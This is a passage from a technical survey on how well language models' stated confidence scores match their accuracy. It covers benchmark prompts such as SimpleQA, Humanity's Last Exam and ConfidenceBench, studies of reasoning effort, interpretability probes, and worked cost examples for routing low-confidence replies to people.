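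Developers with access to token probabilities can also combine the two kinds of confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues weight the possible ratings by the probability that the model gives to each. In its simplest form, with v for a rating and P(v) for its probability, this is

weighted confidence = Σ_v v · P(v)

If the model gives probability 0.6 to a rating of 95, 0.3 to 90 and 0.1 to 60, the weighted confidence is 57 + 27 + 6 = 90. Two answers with the same written rating of 95 can then have different scores, which breaks many of the ties caused by round numbers. In text classification, weighted confidence scored 2.3 points higher than the written rating on a measure of how accuracy rises as a system withholds its least confident answers. It required no extra calls.

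### The reporting checklist for the example prompt

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for studies that compare stated and token confidence. Suppose that a developer wants to compare the "confidence" field in the example prompt with the token probability of the "answer" field. The checklist would then require the following details:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The full prompt, including the field order, and the sampling settings |
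| Scored answer | That token confidence and the grade both refer to the model's own answer, even when the answer key has a different one |
| Scoring context | All text before the answer, including the chat template, the "reasoning" field and the opening quotation mark |
| Token aggregation | How the probabilities of the tokens in "polonium" become one score, such as their geometric mean |
| Correctness rule | Whether "Po" and "element 84" count as correct |
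| Metrics | AUROC as well as ECE |
| ECE estimator | The number and type of bins |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for the difference between the two methods, calculated on the same questions |
| Supplied answer | If the model rates an answer from elsewhere, its source and exact wording |

The rule for marking answers correct can greatly affect the gap in ECE. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with an accepted answer, the gap changed by 0.181 on average in the first context, but by only 0.005 in the last. The choice of ECE estimator never changed the average gap by more than 0.027.

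The example prompt puts "reasoning" before "answer", so if the reasoning ends with "so the first element was polonium", the model will probably give "polonium" a probability close to 1 in the answer field, however weak the reasoning was. Kim and Kang did not prompt for reasoning, so their finding that token confidence ranks answers best when calculated in the original prompt may not apply here. The developer could delete the reasoning before calculating the probability, but the score would then come from a different context from the one in which the model produced the answer.

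## Comparisons of many models under one prompt

Researchers who build a benchmark give every model the same questions and the same request for confidence, so differences in wording cannot explain differences between models. The resulting ranking applies only to that prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the answer to the user's turn, which lowered some models' confidence ratings far more than others', so a different prompt could change the ranking. Models given the same prompt also still differ in accuracy, which has a large effect on calibration scores.

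### The prompts of SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Two confidence prompts have become common reference points. One comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The prompt gives the question and asks for a "best guess" and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, in a JSON object with the fields "answer" and "confidence_score". The object has no field for reasoning, and the prompt doesn't explain what 0% and 100% mean.

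Wei and colleagues sorted the ratings into 15 bins of equal width and plotted the accuracy in each bin. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was consistently well below it. The larger models were better calibrated, with GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview ahead of o1-mini. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct. For o1-preview the two roughly matched, so answer frequency was better calibrated than stated confidence, but measuring it took 100 calls per question.

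*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reuses this prompt and reports that models from several families still give high confidence scores to wrong answers. When a model says it doesn't know, its score is almost always near zero, so the paper concludes that the score adds little to what the reply already says. That is fair for replies that admit ignorance, but when a model does answer, the score also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. The plots by Wei and colleagues show that it does so to some extent.

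The other prompt comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in more than a hundred subjects. The system message specifies three lines labeled "Explanation", "Answer" and "Confidence", with the confidence between 0% and 100%. The order is the same as in the example prompt, but the reply is plain text. A second model, o3-mini, then compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence.

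Under the instructions, o3-mini records a confidence of 100 if a reply contains no confidence score. Under these rules, a model that writes only that it doesn't know gets the worst possible result, a wrong answer with complete certainty, but the same reply counts as perfectly calibrated if the model adds "Confidence: 0%".

The exam's calibration measure is a root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE:

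RMS calibration error = √( Σ_b (n_b / N) · (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so root-mean-square calibration error is never smaller than ECE with the same bins. For the ten answers in the first section's worked example, it is √(0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.10²), or about 0.184, compared with an ECE of 0.18. The exam's results give this error in percentage points.

### Why calibration error falls when accuracy rises

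In the first results, every model had a very high calibration error. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89, while o1 answered 8.0% correctly and had an error of 83.

Suppose that a model writes 90 after every answer. All its answers have the same confidence, so its calibration error is simply the distance between 0.90 and its accuracy a. The Brier score follows from the share of right and wrong answers:

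calibration error = |0.90 − a|

Brier score = a · 0.10² + (1 − a) · 0.90²

| Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.82 | 0.746 | 0.50 |
| 74% | 0.16 | 0.218 | 0.50 |

The model looks far better calibrated at 74% accuracy, but its ratings are just as useless for finding its mistakes.

The next table compares the published calibration errors of real models with the error this imaginary model, with its constant 90% confidence, would have at the same accuracy. The first two rows come from Phan and colleagues. The third comes from the August 2025 version of Scale AI's leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale AI built the exam with the Center for AI Safety. The remaining rows come from the leaderboard's November 2026 version, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

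| Model | Accuracy (%) | Published error | Error with a constant 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 87 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 82 |
| Most accurate model, August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 44 |
| Second most accurate model, November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 44 |
| Most accurate model, November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 35 |

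The leading model's error fell from 50 to 39 between August 2025 and November 2026, entirely because accuracy rose. The earlier leader's error was 15 points lower than a constant confidence of 90% would have given, while the later leader's was 4 points higher.

Accuracy does not fully explain calibration error, though. Two models each got about 46% of the questions right, but one had an RMS calibration error of 51 and the other 20. The difference between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the RMS error, so the second model's average stated confidence was at most about 67%. It must have given many more low ratings than the other models. Calibration figures are not available for every recent model. For example, the leaderboard gives an accuracy of 46.1% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error.

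The way the organizers chose the questions also raised the first calibration errors. Contributors tested each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, and could submit a question with an exact answer only if all of them failed. This kind of filter can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. If a model reports a confidence of 80 on 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, its calibration error is zero, but on a benchmark that keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong, the error is 80. Models that weren't used to filter the questions also did badly, such as Grok 2 with an error of 87, but they may well fail on many of the same questions. The first results therefore show that models report high confidence on these questions even though the questions are too hard for them, but they are a poor guide to how overconfident the models are on ordinary questions.

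Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If 15% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with a confidence of 100 would score 85% and have a calibration error of 15. Phan and colleagues put the expert disagreement rate on the public questions at 15.4%, though not every disagreement means the key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports lower calibration errors after its researchers repaired flawed questions. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28 and Grok-4.1's from 83 to 47. On the whole exam, GPT-5.2's fell from 45 to 36 and Grok-4.1's from 73 to 63. The paper suggests that flawed questions may lead models to give confident wrong answers, but in some cases the model was probably right and the key wrong.

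Phan and colleagues describe high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object with two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has no calibration error, although every answer is a hallucination. If the model instead always answered correctly but still stated 0%, its error would be 100, even though it never hallucinated. The objection is sound because calibration error measures how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, not whether the model should have answered.

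The Center for AI Safety uses miscalibration on the exam as one of six tests in an index that ranks models by risk, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. A developer could improve a model's place in this ranking by making it more accurate, even if the model still wrote 90 after every answer.

### ConfidenceBench

A newer benchmark uses the Brier score as its main measure. In the study by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, 15 models answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each. The questions come in four equal groups:

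- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations with several steps
- the exact wording of well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*
- "unknowable" facts, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

The prompt asks for JSON with an "answer" and a "probability", a whole number from 0 to 100. Unlike the prompts of SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, it explains three points on the scale: 100 is complete certainty, 50 is a coin flip and 25 is a random guess among the four options.

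A model that guesses at random and states 25 every time is right a quarter of the time, so its expected Brier score is

0.25 · (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 · (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1406 + 0.0469 = 0.1875

The researchers use this as their baseline, and five of the 15 models score worse. But it is an odd standard for a model that answers many of the questions correctly. A model whose confidence in every answer equalled its overall accuracy a would have a Brier score of a(1 − a). At 67% accuracy that is 0.22, which is worse than the random guesser's score. The last column of the table gives a(1 − a) for each model as a fairer comparison.

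| | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Brier score for always stating its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
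| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the random baseline, but its confidence ratings were better than a constant rating would have been. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done equally well with a constant rating of 69, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better with a constant 55. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's ratings were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100, and they had little relation to its accuracy.

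The ranking by Brier score differs from the ranking by accuracy. GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all got about 70% of the questions right, but their Brier scores range from 0.133 to 0.213. At the top, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same Brier score, but Gemini made fewer mistakes, while Claude's confidence ratings were a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. On these results, a developer who plans to use every answer would prefer Gemini, and one who can send doubtful answers to a person might prefer Claude.

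Some of these differences are fragile. With only 200 questions, a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 might disappear on another set. The human tester was a single volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. (The tester's published scores in the four groups average 66%, not 70.5%, so at least one of these figures is wrong.)

Refusals also affect the scores. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in 18.7% of cases, often because it declined to reproduce text from a copyrighted book. The researchers treated each such reply as a random guess with a confidence of 25, which gives an average Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). A wrong answer with a confidence of 95 scores 0.9025, so a model can improve its overall score by refusing questions it would have answered wrongly with high confidence.

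The mixture of questions probably helped the best models too. Some questions, such as the color of a kiosk, can obviously only be guessed at, and a model does much better if it reports a confidence of 25 on those and a high number after a calculation. The questions of Humanity's Last Exam give fewer clues about how confident to be. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an ECE of 0.069 and 0.086 on ConfidenceBench, but calibration errors of 46 and 51 points on the exam. The exam's measure is somewhat stricter, but that can't account for such a large gap.

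### Whether longer reasoning improves stated confidence

Studies disagree on whether reasoning models state their confidence more accurately. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same bases, all with about 32 billion parameters. Both kinds got the same instructions to solve the question step by step, reason about confidence, and then choose one of ten ranges from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model was better on all three metrics (ECE, Brier score and AUROC).

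Higher accuracy cannot explain all of this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 0.78 for GLM-Z1 and 0.89 for GLM-4. This difference is larger than the difference in accuracy.

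Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to "slow thinking", in which a model considers alternatives and revisits earlier steps. They stopped the reasoning at different points and found that calibration improved steadily as the reasoning continued, but not in non-reasoning models. Removing the alternatives and revisions from the reasoning made calibration worse. Non-reasoning models also improved when given solved examples of slow thinking.

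The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in all 16 figures for the six datasets, so one set is probably a copying mistake. This casts doubt on the comparison of Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off, which would otherwise be the cleanest in the study because both conditions use the same model.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested four commercial or larger reasoning models and found that stated confidence was often above 85% even for wrong answers. ECE was lower on datasets where accuracy was higher. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as it would be for a model that stated the same confidence on every dataset and was overconfident on all of them.

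They then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where more reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by more.

Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero by definition, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. That average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort. This is the basis for the claim that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. However, these questions exclude every case in which more reasoning led to the right answer. Over all the datasets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average.

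| | Yoon and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reasoning against non-reasoning models | Low, medium and high effort in reasoning models |
| Models | Six open-weight models with about 32 billion parameters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini |
| Tasks | Factual recall, and multiple-choice questions that need reasoning | Multiple-choice questions, and factual recall on SimpleQA |
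| Measures | ECE, Brier score and AUROC | ECE and the largest gap in any bin |

The two sets of results are mostly compatible, because a model can gain from reasoning at all but gain little from reasoning longer. They conflict on factual recall, where Yoon and colleagues found better calibration and Mei and colleagues found that extra effort made it worse. Question difficulty may partly explain this, because SimpleQA contains questions selected because GPT-4 models tended to get them wrong. Another possible reason is that Yoon and colleagues made every model reason about its confidence as well as its answer. Mei and colleagues also did not report AUROC for the effort levels, so confidence may have risen even more for right answers than for wrong ones.

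Their study offers some support for asking a model to criticize its own reasoning. In a second call, they gave the earlier reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to find flaws before rating the answer. This lowered ECE for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but raised it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A neutral request to reconsider, with no mention of flaws, slightly raised average ECE. Changing the original prompt, for example by asking for step-by-step analysis or several guesses, made little difference in these models.

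In the more recent ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, with accuracy between 74.9% and 76.6%. Since accuracy hardly changed, most of the improvement from low to standard effort must have come from the confidence ratings, and high effort brought no further gain. But the Brier scores at low effort varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.016, so even the improvement from low to standard effort is uncertain.

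## Studies of how confidence is represented inside the model

A model could fill in the "confidence" field of the example prompt without evaluating its answer, just because high numbers usually follow answers. Researchers can test this in open-weight models by reading and changing the activations, which are lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. The model updates each list layer by layer, and the final list for the last token determines what it writes next.

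### When the model computes its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, compared two hypotheses. One is that a model computes its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and the answer. The other is that it evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

The main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" without any reasoning. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", so the model's next token began the rating. Activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so they cannot reflect the request that follows. If changing them changes the rating, the model must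 have stored relevant information there before it reached the request.

The first method was steering. The researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects in layers 21–25. At the final colon, the same change worked best in layers 30–35. It had no effect one token after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

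Patching tests whether the information at one position is enough to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the tokens of the answer with averages over other answers, and the ratings fell to the lowest phrase. They then put back the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because those activations directly produce the rating.

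Another experiment tested whether the model's ratings depend on the information at the line break by replacing the activations there with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This disrupted some of the ratings, again most strongly around layer 25.

The activations at the line break might only contain a copy of the answer, so the researchers also swapped them between questions. Replacing the line-break activations of a confidently answered question with those from a low-confidence one lowered its rating, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. The opposite swap raised ratings. Both effects peaked at layer 26 and were larger than the disruption from swapping activations between two questions with similar confidence.

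These experiments are good evidence that Gemma evaluates an answer right after giving it and uses the result later, but weaker evidence that this is the main route from the answer to the confidence rating. In one test, Kumaran and colleagues prevented all later tokens from attending to the answer, and 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% still changed. Some of the information must therefore take other routes, and part of the evaluation may happen at tokens after the request. The researchers accept that other routes may contribute, but consider storing the evaluation for later use the dominant one.

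The answers were also short, usually a few tokens, and the main tests suppressed reasoning. The pattern largely held with a 0–100 scale, on mathematics problems and in Qwen 2.5 7B, but the swaps produced only a statistically nonsignificant trend on MMLU. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, patching and swapping worked, but averaging out the line break had no effect, probably because the written reasoning contained much of the same information. None of the tests used JSON. In the example prompt, the corresponding position would be the punctuation that closes the "answer" field.

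### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the mean and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%, which suggests that stated confidence is more than a readout of token probabilities.

However, the additional information is not necessarily about correctness. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

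A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that the ratings also reflect how committed a model is to its answer. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then chose in a later step whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

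That gap alone proves little, because even perfectly calibrated ratings can produce it. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues described earlier, ratings that exactly matched the chance of a correct answer had an AUROC of 0.83 for correctness. If a model with such ratings withheld every answer rated below 0.5, the ratings would predict its choices with an AUROC of 1, a gap of 0.17.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probability could predict. In the four non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold the answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). Kumaran interprets this remainder as readiness to commit to an answer. A persistent misjudgment would produce the same pattern, because a model that overrates an answer carries that error into both its rating and its later choice, regardless of whether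 the answer is right. On either interpretation, part of the rating reflects a real property of the model that doesn't help predict whether the answer is correct.

The activations in these tests also predicted the model's behavior well, but predicted whether it was right only modestly. Researchers often read activations with a probe, a small classifier or regression model trained to predict something from them. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied right after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had received any prompt about withholding answers. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness in Gemma 3 27B just before the model chose an answer.

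### Probes compared with stated confidence

Other probes have predicted accuracy much better than the model's stated confidence, especially when the task was to predict how often a model answers a question correctly. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration, which compares a confidence score with the correctness of one reply, from capability calibration, which compares it with μ, the share of correct replies the model would give if it answered the same question many times.

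These are the same two targets as for confidence ratings given after and before the answer. For a score s, the capability Brier score is the average of (s − μ)². It omits the μ(1 − μ) term that randomness in the replies adds to the expected loss for a single reply, so it is not comparable with the Brier scores in earlier sections.

The researchers estimated μ from 100 replies per question. They asked each model how likely it was to answer the question correctly, without showing it an answer. They also trained a probe on activations at the end of the question. The table gives the capability Brier scores (lower is better) on TriviaQA.

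| Source of confidence | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number from 0 to 1 | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.081 |
| Probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

Olmo's stated confidence was hardly better than a random number at predicting whether its answers were correct, but a probe trained on its activations did much better. Part of the probe's advantage came from training on graded questions. Using graded questions to rescale the stated confidence closed a little over half of the gap.

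For gpt-oss-20b, the rescaled numbers were slightly better than the probe. Even without rescaling, the model's stated confidence was better than the probe on five of the seven datasets, possibly because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and can work on a question before it states a number.

Easy tests can also make stated confidence look better calibrated than a probe. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) studied models that judge which of two replies is better. On the difficult JudgeBench, a probe lowered the ECE of Qwen 32B from 0.107 to 0.059. On the easier RewardBench, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.027 and the probe 0.106. The judges were usually right on RewardBench, so their tendency to state high confidence looked like good calibration.

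A probe can also detect errors accurately without providing a useful confidence score, because it may not predict whether the final answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong intermediate results into arithmetic problems. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, probes detected the altered problems with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting which of those problems the model would answer incorrectly.

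### Training a model to state what a probe reads

Users of commercial models cannot run a probe because they have no access to the activations. A developer could instead train the model to state the probe's score as its confidence. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with two reasoning models in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*.

The probe was trained on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using activations from the point between the reasoning and the answer. For Qwen3-14B, it had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015 on other TriviaQA questions, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On SimpleQA Verified, where the model answered only about 7% correctly, the ECE was 0.075 for the probe and 0.661 for stated confidence.

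To transfer this signal, the researchers sampled 20 replies to each training question and replaced the confidence in each reply with the probe's score. In one reply, the model wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed the 85 to 66 but kept the wrong answer. A second model filtered out replies whose wording no longer matched the new number. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of the original model on 10,000 of the edited replies.

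The table shows average results for Qwen3-14B on three question sets not used in training. ConfTuner is the earlier method that trains ratings directly on correctness.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Trained on the share of correct replies | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
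| Trained on the probe's score for each reply | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Trained on the probe's average score for each question | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

The same fine-tuning without the new numbers left ECE at 0.522, so the improvement came from the probe's scores. The method needs no reinforcement learning, unlike training with calibration rewards. However, ConfTuner had a better AUROC and Brier score, so correctness labels can work about as well as a probe.

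The share of correct replies was a more accurate label than the probe's score, but training on it produced a less well-calibrated model. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn because it comes from information already in the model's activations. When accuracy varies in ways the activations do not reflect, the model can only memorize the label for each training question, which does not help with new questions. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not directly show that the trained model uses the same internal signal as the probe.

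The probe mainly distinguishes questions the model can answer correctly from questions it can't. Among replies to the same question, its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was only 0.650, and choosing the reply with the highest score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer. This explains why labeling every reply with its question's average score worked at least as well as labeling replies individually.

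Consistent mistakes remain hard to detect. In a multiple-choice test, the probe's average score was still 0.67 for wrong answers that the model gave under every order of the options. A model that always answered "radium" could therefore remain confident after this training.

### How a real signal can produce a poor number

A model can compute a good estimate and still convert it into a bad number. Suppose that its internal estimate is perfectly calibrated and takes the values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 equally often. The model writes 90 in the first case and 95 in the other two:

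| Internal estimate | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 90 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 95 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 95 |

The internal estimate has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.78, while the stated number has an ECE of 0.33 and an AUROC of 0.71. Swapping in the activations from an answer with an internal estimate of 0.9 would still raise the rating of a 0.3 answer from 90 to 95. The experiments on Gemma would therefore show a real signal in this model too. Rescaling the ratings could correct the average error, but it could not separate the two groups that share the rating 95. Clustering on round numbers and training that favors high ratings could both cause the model to convert its internal estimates into stated ratings this way.

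*Wired for Overconfidence* offers some evidence that particular parts of a model raise its stated confidence. The researchers looked for cases where a model was confident in a wrong answer but much less confident when they replaced that answer with the correct one. In two models with 3 billion parameters, they traced most of this effect to a small set of components, mainly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting the ten most important components in Qwen2.5-3B cut ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111. They measured ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, so much of the gain may have come from lower confidence ratings overall.

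A model's stated confidence may also draw on a different signal from the one that best predicts its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B answered a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. Both probes worked, but they relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). This is weaker evidence for separate signals than it may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

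Miao and Ungar also compared the average difference in activations between high and low confidence with the average difference between high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the two differences were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for an answer and a rating together, as the example prompt does, the similarity fell as low as −0.63.

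They call this "reasoning contamination", but they report recording the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the combined request may be the cause. The published comparison covers one base model with 7 billion parameters, so it is not yet a good reason to ask for the rating in a separate call.

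## Evidence from applications and from human readers

A developer who can't read a model's activations can still prompt it for self-reported confidence. This is worth doing only if it improves decisions, such as which answers to use and which to check.

### Choosing which replies to check

The usual decision rule is selective answering, in which the program accepts every reply at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Raising the threshold sends more replies to the person, but it also lowers the error rate among accepted replies, provided the confidence ratings rank right answers above wrong ones.

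Suppose a developer picks a threshold of 90 because it sounds strict, then grades 200 replies to see how well it works:

| Stated confidence | Replies | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| 95 | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| 90 | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Below 90 | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The threshold accepts 190 of the 200 replies, and 35 of those are wrong. It rejects only 7 of the 42 errors, so the error rate is 18% among accepted replies, compared with 21% among all replies. These numbers are invented, but Dai and Wang found that ratings clustered in a similar way at 90, 95 and 100.

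The graded sample can also show which threshold would be better. Let h be the cost of having a person handle a reply and k the cost of accepting a wrong one. If the person always finds the right answer, accepting a reply with probability p of being correct is cheaper when

(1 − p) · k < h, or p > 1 − h/k

If a check costs $1 and an error costs $10, the program should accept a reply without a check only when its probability of being correct is above 0.90. Replies with a stated confidence of 95 don't qualify, because their accuracy is only 0.80.

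| Rule | Replies accepted | Errors accepted | Replies checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 200 | 42 | 0 | $420 |
| Threshold of 90 | 190 | 35 | 10 | $360 |
| Threshold of 95 | 150 | 21 | 50 | $260 |
| Threshold of 100 | 60 | 3 | 140 | $170 |
| Check everything | 0 | 0 | 200 | $200 |

A threshold of 90 costs more than checking every reply. A threshold of 100 costs the least, but it saves only $30 compared with checking every reply.

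The developer could instead correct the scores as in the first section, so that 95 becomes 0.80. The formula then applies directly, and the developer doesn't need to do any new grading if the costs change. Neither method can separate the 72 right answers rated 95 from the 18 wrong ones.

If 57 of 60 sampled replies rated 100 are correct, the true accuracy at that rating could still be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. The sample must come from the same task the ratings will be used on. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, corrected P(True) on TriviaQA and used it to decide which PopQA questions small open-weight models should answer. At a threshold of 0.75, this did worse than a prompt that just told the models they could abstain.

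The program could also send doubtful replies to a stronger model, but that model makes mistakes too. In the example, 101 of the 140 replies rated below 100 were already correct. A stronger model that got 80% of these questions right would answer 112 correctly, so the 140 extra calls would add 11 correct answers.

In document extraction, one reply may contain many values, such as the date, supplier and total of an invoice. If each of ten values has an independent 98% chance of being correct, the whole record is correct only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. A single confidence rating for the record can't show which value to check, so the prompt should ask for a rating beside each value.

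### Medical questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. A second prompt showed the model its answer and asked for a score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

| Model | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
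| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 8.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.4% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 9.6% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 0.127 |

These calibration errors look small, but Gemini's is almost equal to its error rate, as it would be if the model always stated 100. If Gemini was overconfident at every level, its average rating was 99.8, so its ratings varied too little for a threshold to be much use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more mistakes, but its ECE was only about half its error rate, so it must have given lower ratings more often. ECE doesn't measure whether those lower ratings went to its incorrect answers.

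Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The models were also least accurate in social and preventive medicine, which alone could explain much of the difference. Whatever the cause, a confidence threshold chosen on a mixture of specialties could let through too many errors in the harder ones. Boie and colleagues suggest sending low-confidence answers to a person. Raising the threshold reduces confident errors but withholds more correct answers, effects that they mistakenly attribute to lowering it.

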